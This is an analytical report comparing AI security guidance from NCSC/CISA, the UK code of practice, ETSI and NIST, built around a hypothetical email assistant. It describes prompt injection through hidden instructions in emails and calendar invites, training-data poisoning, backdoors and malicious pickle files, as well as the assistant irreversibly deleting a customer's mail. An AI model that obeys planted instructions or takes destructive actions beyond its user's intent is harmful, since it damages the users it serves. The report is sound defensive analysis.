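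In the most useful passage, NCSC and CISA advise that if an AI component needs to trigger actions, such as amending files or sending output to other systems, the provider should apply "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions", with fail-safes outside the model if necessary. Google's paper on policy engines made the same point in much more detail 18 months later. Because such limits also stop honest mistakes, this is the one instruction in the guidelines that could have saved the correspondence. However, it is a single bullet point, and the agencies give no advice on which actions to restrict. They suggest a confirmation step before sensitive data goes to an outside service, but don't suggest asking the user before an irreversible action.

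The third passage concerns monitoring. After release, a provider should measure the system's outputs and performance to detect "sudden and gradual changes in behaviour affecting security". This includes data drift, in which the data a model receives in use slowly diverges from its training data, without any attacker being involved. But monitoring for change would not catch an assistant that has undervalued old emails since its release. Even if its judgement got worse, someone would have to decide that deleting a customer's mail affects security when the customer had asked the assistant to tidy up.

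Under the guideline on release, a provider should release a system only after effective security evaluation, such as benchmarking and red teaming. NCSC and CISA add in brackets that other tests, "such as safety or fairness", are out of scope. They mention unsafe capabilities only once in the 17 guidelines, where they list information about them among the assets to protect from attackers.

There is a good case for the exclusion. The agencies specialise in cyber security, not fairness, and their further reading list includes work by others on the wider risks, such as the Center for AI Safety's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The wording also implies that safety tests exist and that somebody runs them. But the exclusion means that a provider following the threat modelling instruction considers at the design stage what happens if its assistant behaves unexpectedly, then finds no release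 test to measure how often it does. A large laboratory may have a separate safety team to fill this gap, but a small company that uses the guidelines as its checklist probably doesn't.

The guidelines cover behaviour under attack better, though less fully than one might expect. NCSC and CISA name prompt injection in the introduction as an example of a new kind of attack, but none of the 17 guidelines mentions it. A provider would have to build its defence from the general instructions to check inputs, look for adversarial ones, red-team the system and restrict its actions. The NCSC has since warned that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection completely. If that is right, the bullet point on restricting actions is the most important one in the document.

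### Answering for a model that someone else trained

Google's map assigns Rogue Actions to the companies that build on models, whereas NCSC and CISA say that whoever supplies an AI component should "take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further down the supply chain". Their reason is that users usually can't see enough of the component, or don't know enough, to judge its risks. These users include companies that build the component into their own products. A supplier that can't remove a risk has to tell users what they and their own customers are accepting, and advise them on how to use the component securely.

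The email assistant's supply chain has three parties: the developer that trained the model, the assistant company that builds on it, and the customer. The assistant company is both a user of the developer's model and a provider to the customer. It is responsible to the customer for a model it didn't train and can't inspect or repair.

The assistant company can still investigate the developer's security before signing a contract, limit the data it sends, restrict what the assistant can do, test the finished product and keep a second supplier in reserve. The developer should support those who have to evaluate model changes, for example by offering previews of new models and keeping versions separate, so that the assistant company can test an update before it reaches customers.

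This arrangement is sensible for ordinary security flaws. If the developer's servers leak data, the developer is at fault and can fix them. It suits prompt injection less well, because no developer can promise to prevent it, so the developer's duty becomes warning of the risk rather than removing it. The developer warns the company offering the assistant, which warns the customer, who is the least able of the three to do anything about it.

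The principle covers "security outcomes", so it doesn't clearly apply to harmful actions that involve no attacker. That leaves only the general instruction to be clear with users about known limitations and failure modes. This seems hard to justify by the agencies' own reasoning. They put the burden on suppliers because suppliers know more about the component and can do more to change it, which is at least as true when a model misjudges old emails as when it follows a hidden instruction.

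### The British code of practice

The guidelines also gave providers no way to show that they had followed them. In May 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a voluntary code of practice that would become the basis of an international standard. Its consultation drew 123 responses, and 80 percent of those who answered the main question backed the plan, according to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Some opponents thought another standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the requirements to be compulsory at once.

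Respondents were less satisfied with the level of detail. Only 45 percent thought the draft had enough, 32 percent thought it didn't, and the rest didn't know. The UK government called the 45 percent a majority and declined to add more detailed provisions because it did not want the code to be prescriptive. Instead, it commissioned a separate implementation guide written by John Sotiropoulos of the software company Kainos, according to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025).

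The UK government published the final version of its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code is an addendum to a more general code for software. It openly builds on the 2023 guidelines and keeps several of their headings almost unchanged. It has 13 principles in five phases. The fifth phase, end of life, is new and requires organisations to dispose of data and models securely when they retire a system or hand it to someone else.

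The code also sets out who should do what. Developers create or adapt models and systems, System Operators deploy them, and Data Custodians control the data. End-users and "affected entities" are included mainly so that the others inform and protect them. Companies that sell models without developing or deploying them are probably outside the code. A company that trains a model and a company that builds an email assistant on it are both Developers, so most provisions don't distinguish between them, even though only the first can retrain the model.

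Some of the new provisions improve on the guidelines. One addresses poisoned public data, which Google's controls do little to counter. The UK government accepts that developers will probably discover such poisoning only after training, "if at all". It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data, and recommends recording at least each scraped page's address and collection date. These records don't stop an attacker from planting text on a website, but if someone reports that a site was hostile in a particular month, the developer can find out whether the text went into its model.

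The code is also firmer about permissions. When an AI system interacts with other systems, its permissions must be risk-assessed and limited to what its functions require. A system must be able to withstand attacks, "unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The code gives human oversight its own principle, which the 2023 guidelines did not.

The British code, however, shifts responsibility. It drops the 2023 guidelines' broad statement about taking responsibility for everyone further down the supply chain, but it keeps the duty to pass on warnings and makes it a requirement. Developers must tell System Operators about threats they can't resolve, and System Operators must tell End-users. A company that relies on an external provider must carry out due diligence on it and should make sure that the provider follows the code. The company must also re-run evaluations on any released model it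 intends to use. The assistant company can run these evaluations, within limits, but it can hardly audit a large model developer.

In the foreword to the January 2025 response, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised separate binding requirements for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, alongside a stronger AI Safety Institute. The government's September 2026 update on its AI work listed no bill to introduce such requirements. The argument that safety tests belong outside a cyber security code is weaker while those requirements don't exist.

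### From code to standard

The UK took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three bodies that the EU officially recognises as European standards organisations (ETSI, 2026). It chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, its standards are free, and it usually works quickly. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It then consulted national standards bodies in more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), and in December 2025 adopted the text as a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025).

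Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* described the specification as 13 principles that expand into 72 trackable ones. The British code already had the same 72 provisions, in the same order and in nearly the same words, and ETSI left in a definition that refers to "the voluntary Code". ETSI mostly added supporting material: formal numbering, a mapping of the roles onto those in the EU's AI Act, a guide with worked examples such as a hospital chatbot and a fraud detector, and a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing whether a system conforms.

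Some of the provisions are easy to assess. An assessor can check whether a developer has a published vulnerability disclosure policy, an inventory of assets, and hashes of a model's components. Other provisions have no threshold. For example, ETSI requires a system to withstand adversarial attacks but doesn't specify how many or how sophisticated.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The table counts the provisions under each principle that contain at least one "shall".

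| Principle (shortened) | Phase | Provisions | With a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats | Design | 5 | 4 |
| 2. Design for security | Design | 9 | 8 |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Design | 7 | 5 |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | Design | 5 | 1 |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Development | 7 | 6 |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Development | 6 | 5 |
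| 7. Secure the supply chain | Development | 6 | 6 |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Development | 6 | 3 |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Development | 6 | 2 |
| 10. Communicate with End-users | Deployment | 5 | 4 |
| 11. Maintain updates and patches | Maintenance | 4 | 2 |
| 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Maintenance | 4 | 1 |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | End of life | 2 | 2 |

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a requirement. But principles 4, 9 and 12, which come closest to addressing what a model does, have only four requirements among their 15 provisions. Companies must put released systems through a security assessment, test them before deployment, log what the system and its users do, and support human oversight with technical measures where they rely on it to control a risk. The code only recommends that they analyse the logs, design the system so that people can oversee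 it, and retest after a major update.

The wording is probably weaker because these things are hard to specify. Anyone can verify that logs exist, but whether somebody analysed them well is a matter of opinion. Still, a company can claim to meet every requirement in the standard while doing little about its model's behaviour.

The email assistant might well pass. Its makers would surely argue that tidying an inbox requires deletion, and if it does, the assistant's permission to delete messages meets the rule on permissions. Whether it failed to withstand "AI system failure" depends on whether a bad judgement counts as a failure, and ETSI doesn't define the term. The most helpful provision would be the recommendation that operators analyse their logs to make sure models "continue to produce desired outputs". This is broader than the 2023 guideline on monitoring, which covered only changes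 that affect security, and it would include the loss of three years of email. But the recommendation is optional, and the analysis happens after the messages have been deleted.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's version has been valid since 31 December 2025. EVS (2025), the Estonian body, lists no related directive or regulation, and adopting a standard doesn't make it law. ETSI describes EN 304 223 as positioned to support the cyber security provisions of the AI Act. That is weaker than being a harmonised standard, one whose reference the European Commission has published so that companies following it can presume they comply with the law. For now, the pressure to follow EN 304 223 has to come from customers. The UK's AI Standards Hub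 expects organisations to cite it in procurement and supplier requirements, and to use it as evidence in audits.

In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that the conformance specification was still in development and that the UK would soon update its code to match the standard. In July 2026, DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) still described that update as coming "shortly". The delay does little harm because the code and the standard are so similar.

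ETSI has since extended the series, mostly to cover infrastructure. Its TS 104 033 sets requirements for the data centres and cloud platforms that run AI, including isolating customers who share the same chips and recovering a training run after a failure or cyberattack, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). ETSI also announced a technical report that would apply EN 304 223 to generative AI, with a focus on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, but not harmful actions by agents.

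Evidence on uptake is thin. A DSIT-commissioned survey of 50 companies that sell AI security services, run from November 2025 to January 2026, found that 92 percent knew of the code, 86 percent knew of the standard, and half referred to them when creating or selling services. But these companies have the most to gain from knowing the standard, and the interviewers prompted them with its name. The service these companies most often sell is penetration testing, which Lipner and Howard thought could only confirm that earlier work had succeeded. By contrast, DSIT (2026) reported in May that 31 percent of UK businesses in a separate government survey were adopting or exploring AI, and that 76 percent of those had no cyber security practices to manage its risks. Half of the AI security sellers thought legislation would help them expand what they offer.

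There is a precedent for that in EN 303 645, another ETSI baseline, which covers smart devices such as cameras and televisions. Australia based compulsory rules on it that took effect on 4 March 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). The UK has had its own smart-device law since 2024, and DSIT says that every device inspectors tested recently met its rules on passwords. An inspector can check a password rule in a few minutes, but there is no equally quick way to check whether a language model will withstand an attack that no one has thought of yet.

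## NIST's secure development profile for generative AI

NIST wrote its AI guidance largely for organisations that make models, whereas the joint guidelines mainly address companies that build on other organisations' models. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still publishes the companion.

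*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is a community profile, meaning a version of the SSDF with recommendations added for one use. NIST held a workshop in January 2024, published a draft on 29 April and released the final text on 26 July as Special Publication 800-218A. The profile is for model producers, "system producers" that build software on a model, and organisations that buy the result. The company selling the email assistant is a system producer. If it trains the model further, it also takes on much of a model producer's work.

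### How the profile is built

NIST kept all 19 practices and 42 tasks of SSDF 1.1, reworded a few of them, and added one practice and six tasks. A practice is a goal, such as protecting code and data from tampering, and a task is something an organisation does to reach it. One table lists all 20 practices and 48 tasks, and gives each task a priority, any advice specific to AI, and pointers to related documents.

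The profile's advice consists of 59 recommendations (R), which organisations should follow; 16 considerations (C), which they should consider following; and 11 notes (N), which only give information. These numbered items cover 38 tasks. The other ten tasks are marked "No additions to SSDF 1.1", so the general guidance applies to them unchanged. NIST therefore tells readers not to use the profile without the SSDF.

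NIST rates a task High priority if it is critically important to the security of model development compared with other tasks. It rates 21 tasks High, 22 Medium and only five Low, so a small company gets little help deciding what to skip. Because each rating applies to a whole task, a firm recommendation and a tentative consideration can share a High rating.

Booth and colleagues say the profile is a starting point and "not a checklist". They expect organisations to adapt the items, and to omit some, after weighing risk, cost and feasibility. The profile describes what to do but mostly not how to do it. SSDF 1.1 gives at least one example of how to carry out each of its tasks, and NIST was considering adding examples for AI to a later version.

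In the label PW.8.2.R2, PW is the group Produce Well-Secured Software, and PW.8 is the practice of testing executable code. PW.8.2 is the task of designing the tests, running them and recording the results, which NIST rates High priority. R2 is the task's second recommendation, which is to retest a model after retraining it or adding new sources of data. The last column points to parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a broader guide to the risks of AI, and to OWASP's list of the ten main vulnerabilities in applications built on language models. The SSDF gives general advice on running the tests under PW.8.2.

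The labels are useful in contracts. For example, a buyer can agree with its suppliers which of them is responsible for PW.8.2 and how that supplier will attest that it did the work.

### Checking the training data

The new practice, PW.3, aims to keep data that could harm a model's security out of its training, testing and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). SSDF 1.1 didn't need such a practice because the data that a conventional program processes doesn't change the program.

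Under PW.3.1, developers analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before they use it. They should verify the data's integrity and, when known, its provenance (where it came from). They should also choose suitable methods for examining and altering the data. Booth and colleagues name eight, including anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and suggest that people might also review the data.

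Like Google's controls, these checks are weakest against an attacker who plants a few documents on a public website before the developer collects them. Booth and colleagues don't say how well any of the eight methods works.

Bias, homogeneity and factual accuracy are a little surprising as topics in a cyber security document, because data can be biased, repetitive or wrong without anyone having attacked it. If all the email company's fine-tuning examples came from people who delete everything older than a month, a check for homogeneity could reveal this before the assistant learned to treat old mail as worthless. However, NIST states the aim of PW.3 as protecting the model's cyber security, so a team that took the aim literally would look for signs of an attacker and might ignore this kind of problem.

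Under PW.3.2, developers track where their data came from when they know, and document which data has no known source. NIST acknowledges in a note that verification is sometimes impossible. This is a sensible compromise, since a later investigator can at least start with the datasets of unknown origin.

In PW.3.3, NIST recommends including adversarial samples in the training and testing data to help prevent attacks. An adversarial sample is an input designed to make a model fail, such as an email with a hidden instruction. In the data, it is paired with the correct response, which in this example is to ignore the instruction. NIST also recommends testing the samples and putting guardrails on their use. The profile doesn't explain why, but a sample paired with the wrong response would teach the model to obey the attack, and testing a model on samples it was trained on would inflate its score.

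### Protecting the weights and the training environment

SSDF 1.1 already included a practice for limiting access to code. Because weights and training data aren't code in the usual sense, NIST widened the practice to "code and data" and added two tasks, both with High priority.

PS.1.2 covers data for training, testing, fine-tuning and alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends). Developers should continuously monitor the integrity of this data and, unless it is public, its confidentiality. They should also consider storing it securely for later reference, if feasible.

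Under PS.1.3, developers should keep weights and configuration settings apart from the training data, give people and programs only the access they need, and monitor the weights for tampering. For closed models, they should also watch for leaks. Further protections should match the risk. The strongest are multi-party authorisation, which requires more than one person to approve an action, and air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks.

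The sixth new task, PO.5.3, is to monitor software running in development environments for suspicious activity. Monitoring tools should raise an alert when "activity involving an AI model" passes a risk threshold. The obvious case is an intruder copying the weights. The wording could also cover alarming behavior by a model under development, for instance while it runs code in a test, but Booth and colleagues don't say whether they intended this.

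### Additions to the older tasks

Several of the most specific additions are in PS.1.1, the SSDF's existing task on storing code. NIST recommends storing reward models separately from the models and the data. Someone who alters a reward model can change what another model learns without touching the training data. Separate storage makes it harder for one intruder to reach all three.

NIST also recommends allowing only indirect access to weights. For example, researchers could send requests to a service that loads the model, without being able to copy the file. NIST further recommends that developers consider preventing all human access to weights. These measures suit a laboratory that keeps its model secret, but they make less sense for a model that anyone can download. NIST exempts open models from monitoring for leaks but not from these measures.

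The profile adds a list of threats to PW.1.1, on threat modelling, including poisoned data, stolen weights and "unwanted content in inputs and outputs". Developers should also consider checking that the model can't make significant security decisions without a human involved. Under PW.5.1, they should log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs, and clean or drop any that cause concern. This is the closest the profile comes to a defence against prompt injection. Booth and colleagues don't use that phrase in the table. They mention "injection-style attacks" once, in the introduction, and otherwise rely on references to OWASP's list to cover the subject.

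NIST's profile lists red teaming and unit, integration, penetration, use case and adversarial testing as ways to test a model. NIST recommends that developers test every model for vulnerabilities, retest after retraining, and keep scanning and testing frequently, mainly with automated methods. It also recommends scanning models for malware and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change what a model does. NIST puts this scan under PW.7.2, a task for reviewing "human-readable code", although model weights are not human-readable.

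Like the European standard, the profile sets no thresholds. It recommends that developers test "in accordance with the organization's code testing policies", so undemanding tests can satisfy the recommendation if those policies allow them.

RV.2.2 covers how to respond to a discovered vulnerability. Developers should consider the time and cost of rebuilding a model, and set criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to roll back to an earlier version. Retraining a model takes longer than patching ordinary software, so rolling back is sometimes the quickest option. Rolling back only works if the earlier version doesn't have the same flaw, and it may well have it if both were trained on the same data.

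### A company fine-tunes someone else's model

The email company could stop calling a model through an API and instead download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on examples of customers' requests and the actions the assistant should take, and build the result into its product. The profile covers both the fine-tuning and the integration.

Under PO.3.3, developers set up their tools to produce "artifacts", records that can serve as evidence of secure development. The profile gives only one AI example, attestations of a training dataset's origin and integrity. Developers have to infer any other artifacts from the tasks.

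| Step | Main tasks | Evidence the company would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model | PW.1.1, PW.4.1, PS.3.1 | Threat model; comparison of candidates; reasons for the choice |
| Acquire it | PW.4.4, PW.6.1 | Source, version and hashes of the files; scan reports; test results for the unmodified model |
| Set up the training environment | PO.5.1, PO.5.3, PS.1.1 | Access lists; configuration; alerts and what staff did about them |
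| Prepare the examples | PW.3.1 to PW.3.3, PS.1.2, PS.3.2 | Origin of each dataset, or a statement that nobody knows it; hashes; record of what the filters removed |
| Fine-tune | PS.1.3, PS.3.1 | Training settings; versions of code and data; hash of the new weights |
| Test | PW.7.2, PW.8.1, PW.8.2 | Test plan; results before and after fine-tuning; list of problems and decisions on each |
| Release | PS.2.1, PS.3.1, PS.3.2 | Digital signature; archived copy; provenance record |
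| Respond to problems | RV.1.1 to RV.3.4 | Logs; users' reports; rollback criteria; cause found for each vulnerability |

When the company acquires the model, it should verify the integrity, provenance and security of the model and any other acquired components under PW.4.4. It can check integrity by comparing hashes, if the maker publishes them. Provenance is harder to verify, because NIST only asks the maker to consider disclosing where the model's training data came from. A maker can therefore follow the profile without disclosing enough for the company to follow it too. In that case, the company can only record what it couldn't find out.

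Customers' real emails would make the most realistic training data, but a model can reveal text it was trained on. NIST recommends tracking models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict them to people who are already allowed to see that data. A company could not sell the assistant to the public under that restriction, so it would probably have to remove personal details from the emails or use invented ones.

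The profile helps the company most with testing. NIST recommends retesting a model after fine-tuning, so the company can't rely on the maker's results, which describe the original model. If the company runs the same attacks on both versions, it can see whether its fine-tuning made the model more likely to obey hidden instructions.

Use case testing could also catch failures that involve no attacker. For example, the company could give the assistant a mailbox containing three years of correspondence, ask it to tidy up, and count the messages it deletes. But NIST lists use case testing only as one option under a practice for finding vulnerabilities. The profile doesn't suggest this test, so testers would have to think of it themselves.

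### What the additions act on

The table below sorts the profile's 75 recommendations and considerations into the four kinds of coverage. It omits the 11 notes because they call for no action. Each item counts once, based on what a developer following it would guard, change or examine. Records about a model or its data count as model artefacts. Items on testing, monitoring or withdrawing a model count as behaviour. They fall under "behaviour under attack" if they mention only vulnerabilities or attacks, and under "with or without an attacker" if they would also help with other failures. Policies, staff training, reporting channels and general risk planning have their own row because they don't act on any one part of the system.

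| Kind of coverage | Prepare | Protect | Produce | Respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and planning | 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Surrounding software | 10 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 19 |
| Model artefacts | 3 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 27 |
| Behaviour under attack | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Behaviour, with or without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Behaviour without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 75 |

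Some placements are debatable. Input and output checks fall under surrounding software because developers write them as code around the model, but one of their purposes is to stop attacks on the model's behaviour. The check for homogeneous data falls under model artefacts, although it might prevent an honest mistake later. Different choices would move a few items between rows but hardly change the overall distribution. Of the 59 items that act on a particular part of the system, 46 concern the software or the artefacts.

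The profile is strongest on model artefacts. It is more specific than either Google's controls or the joint guidelines about how to store weights, reward models and training data.

### What NIST leaves out

Booth and colleagues say that the SSDF and the profile "only address cybersecurity risk management". They tell organisations to manage other risks, such as those to privacy and intellectual property, and refer them to other NIST documents, including one on the wider risks of generative AI that NIST was then drafting.

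This limit is awkward because the profile's title names dual-use models. Executive Order 14110 listed the dangerous abilities that can make a model "dual-use": helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. Booth and colleagues reproduce the definition in their glossary, but none of the 48 tasks is to check whether a model has any of these abilities. A commenter in an online discussion, *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, complained that the draft ignored the danger of releasing such a model and called this "a truly stunning display of ball-dropping". NIST can fairly reply that a security document isn't the place for every risk, but the commenter also thought the draft on wider risks was far too relaxed about weapons.

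Deployment and operation are out of scope too, as they were in SSDF 1.1. NIST doesn't apply this limit very strictly, since it recommends logging all of a model's inputs and outputs and being ready to stop using a model, both of which happen mostly after release. But the limit probably helps explain the profile's biggest gap for agents, which is that no item restricts what the finished model can reach. NIST repeatedly recommends least privilege, but always to restrict who can reach the model, its data or the systems that train it. The company could protect the assistant's weights exactly as NIST recommends and still let the assistant delete any message in a customer's mailbox.

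Booth and colleagues state the limits of the secure development process more openly than most security guidance does. They explain that developers can apply ordinary version control and review to the code that defines a model, but the final weights exist only after training, and it is hard to track everything that shaped them. They tell organisations to follow secure practices fully where possible, to follow them as far as they can elsewhere, and to document what the practices don't cover.

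In that document, the email company might say that it doesn't know what data the original model was trained on, that nobody can review the weights, and that it tested only English emails. A customer would learn more from this than from a statement that the company follows the profile. NIST put the instruction in an introductory chapter and didn't number it, so a buyer who builds a contract from the numbered tasks will miss it.

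### Root causes

Practice RV.3, the SSDF's counterpart to Microsoft's post-mortems, has four tasks: find the root cause of each vulnerability (RV.3.1), look for patterns among the causes (RV.3.2), eliminate the whole class of flaw (RV.3.3), and change the development process so that the cause doesn't return (RV.3.4).

NIST made just one AI-specific addition to the four tasks in RV.3, a note under RV.3.1 that being able to review the training data afterwards can help identify some root causes. That review is possible only if the developer kept the data, which NIST suggests considering but does not require.

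The general guidance still applies to models, and for some flaws it is enough. Many developers have saved models in pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. If a malicious pickle file compromises the email company, the company can ban the format, search its systems for other pickle files and convert them, much as it would ban strcpy. In slides for NIST's January workshop, Beveridge (2024) proposed banning "inherently insecure formats" such as pickle. NIST says only that developers should consider safer ways of saving models, under PW.6.1, which it rates Low priority.

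The guidance is much less useful when the flaw is in the model's behavior. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a calendar invitation, and the assistant might obey it. The company then finds no calendar invitations in its fine-tuning data. Their absence might be the cause, but the company can't be sure without retraining the model with invitations included and checking whether the problem goes away.

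RV.3.3 is even harder because the company has to decide what counts as a similar flaw. Similar flaws might include any hidden instruction in an invitation, or the same instruction in an invoice, in Portuguese or in the text of an image. The company can generate thousands of variants, test them all and train the model to resist those that succeed. It still can't show that it has eradicated the class, because nobody can list every variant.

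NIST could have advised developers to keep every successful attack as a permanent test and run it on every model with the same origins. It could also have advised them to collect new adversarial samples for each new type of input, such as invitations. The profile already covers most of this, including automated regression tests, retesting when data sources change and adversarial samples in training, but it doesn't connect any of these practices to root causes.

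The strongest defence of the blank entries is that in 2024 nobody knew how to eradicate a class of model behaviour, so a recommendation to do so would have been empty. That is a fair point, but NIST could have made it in a note, as it did when it conceded that developers can't always verify provenance. Instead, Booth and colleagues say in their introduction that the SSDF's practices should help model producers address root causes "to prevent recurrences". There is good reason to believe that for the code around a model, but the profile contains little to support it for the model's behaviour.

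### From draft to final text

OpenPolicy (2024), a company that connects technology start-ups with policymakers, copied almost all of the draft's table into its comments. The copy already includes the new practice and all six new tasks. Excluding PS.2.1, which OpenPolicy omitted, the copy has 61 numbered items and the final text has 84. The entries for RV.3.2, RV.3.3 and RV.3.4 were blank in both. The accompanying table shows the most important changes.

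| Task | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Monitor the security and performance of components that host a model | Monitor their security |
| PS.1.1 | Minimise direct access to models | Also allow only indirect access to weights |
| PW.2.1 | An independent person, automated tools or both review the design | Both review it |
| PW.3.1, PW.3.2 | Verify and track the provenance of all data | Do so where the developer knows it, and document where not |
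| PW.3.3 | Use adversarial samples to improve attack detection | Use them to improve attack prevention, with guardrails |
| PW.8.1 | Five kinds of testing | Use case testing as a sixth |
| PW.8.2 | Test models for vulnerabilities | Also retest them after retraining or new data |
| RV.2.2 | Be prepared to roll back to an earlier model | Set criteria for stopping and for rolling back |

Most of these changes improve the profile. Retesting is particularly important because without it a company could rely on tests from before it changed the model. Removing performance from PO.5.3 is a small step back, since a decline in a model's performance can be the first sign of a fault that no attacker caused. NIST kept performance in RV.1.1, the task on logging a model's inputs and outputs.

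Commenters on the draft included OpenAI, Google, IBM and Lockheed Martin, as well as Conjecture and Control AI, two organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI (NIST, 2024). Booth and colleagues thank the commenters but don't say which comments led to which changes.

Some of NIST's changes were probably responses to public comments. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, asked NIST to revise its recommendations on data provenance and on rolling back to earlier models, and NIST revised both. The new wording on provenance is less demanding but more realistic, because developers can't verify where data came from if they don't know. The new wording on rollback is more demanding, since developers now have to decide in advance what would make them withdraw a model. A commenter in the online discussion suggested that developers document why they chose a model, and the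 final text includes this recommendation.

NIST was less receptive to requests that would have widened the profile. M3AAWG's *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group* proposed organising it around a development lifecycle specific to AI and adding a note on how AI systems affect people and society. NIST kept the general software lifecycle and invited readers to adapt it. M3AAWG also wanted guidance on AI coding tools. In the final text, NIST treats AI-generated code like any other code, reasoning that developers should check all of it.

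OpenPolicy suggested adding "automated agents" to the list of threats in PW.1.1, and NIST didn't adopt that either. Two years later, many organisations asked it for guidance on agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews their filings and finds that the most common requests included a profile specific to agents and a layer of fixed rules to control what agents do. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while acting within its authority.

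## NIST's later drafts and the end of the federal attestation rule

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 had little practical effect on the generative AI profile. The order required NIST to write the profile, as NIST's *Secure Software* records, but didn't require companies to follow it, and the profile remains voluntary.

NIST responded with a small edit to its SSDF web page. In January 2025, NIST (2025) still described the profile there as supporting the order. By May 2026, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* no longer included that sentence but still presented the profile as final. The profile's text hasn't changed, and Booth and colleagues still name the revoked order in their abstract. The publication history from NIST (2024) ends with the final version of July 2024, and NIST's page for the profile carried no notice of revision or withdrawal in May 2026.

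NIST invites other organisations to write their own community profiles and offers to list them, but it said in spring 2026 that it knew of none.

### The SSDF 1.2 draft

NIST has been revising the framework on which the AI profile is based. Executive Order 14306, which Trump issued in June 2025, called for an update covering the "secure and reliable development and delivery of software". NIST published a draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft has the same lead author as the AI profile but never mentions AI or the profile.

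The draft adds two practices and seven tasks to version 1.1, for a total of 21 practices and 49 tasks. Under PO.6, developers should continuously improve their tools, methods and handling of vulnerabilities. Under PS.4, they should make software updates robust and reliable, preferably with customers in control of when they install them.

PS.4 is an odd fit in the SSDF because almost everything else there concerns attackers or the flaws they might use. A bad update can do great damage without an attacker, as in July 2024, when a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Booth and colleagues don't mention the case, but they say that PS.4 should help customers "maintain operations and minimize disruptions".

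A company can apply both practices to a model, although neither was written with models in mind. The last column of this table shows how the email company might do this when it replaces the model in its assistant.

| Task | What NIST proposes | What the email company could do |
|---|---|---|
| PO.6.1 | Update development environments as threats and tools change | Adopt new scanners for malicious code in downloaded model files |
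| PO.6.2 | Look for new tools and techniques that help avoid errors | Add newly discovered kinds of hidden instruction to its tests |
| PO.6.3 | Improve the response to vulnerabilities and review old decisions | Check whether a filter it chose instead of retraining still works |
| PS.4.1 | Test every release thoroughly | Run the new model on realistic copies of mailboxes |
| PS.4.2 | Release updates in stages | Give the model to a few customers first and compare how much it deletes |
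| PS.4.3 | Provide a way to roll back | Keep the old model ready to restore |
| PS.4.4 | Keep the update system itself reliable | Let an interrupted download of the weights resume |

PS.4 applies fairly well to models. A staged release could reveal that a new model deletes far more mail than the old one before most customers receive it, even if nobody had predicted that fault. Customer control over updates also helps, since the email company could stay on a model it has tested if the developer keeps that model available. Rolling back helps less than it does with ordinary software. Booth and colleagues want a failed update to return a system to its last good configuration, but restoring the old model doesn't restore the messages that the new one deleted.

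PO.6 carries over less well. One of NIST's examples under PO.6.2 is to adopt programming languages, or language features, that eliminate whole classes of vulnerability. This goes further than banning strcpy, because in some languages a programmer can't easily write a buffer overrun. No training method similarly eliminates a model's vulnerability to hidden instructions. NIST's new examples for secure coding include designing interfaces around "well-structured input formats" that software can easily validate. This suits a web form, but an email assistant has to accept whatever people write in emails.

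### Two documents out of step

The AI profile supplements version 1.1, so if version 1.2 becomes final as drafted, PO.6 and PS.4 will have no AI-specific advice, although model updates are an obvious subject for it. The draft also takes nothing from the profile, so its tasks on protecting training data and weights, and on monitoring development environments, remain outside the main framework.

NIST retired the label PW.3 in 2021, when it moved the contents elsewhere, then reused it for checking training data in the AI profile. In the 1.2 draft, PW.3.1 is still retired and refers readers to PO.1.3, which covers telling suppliers what security requirements they must meet. A buyer who cites "PW.3.1" in a contract therefore needs to name the document, or the supplier could look up the wrong task.

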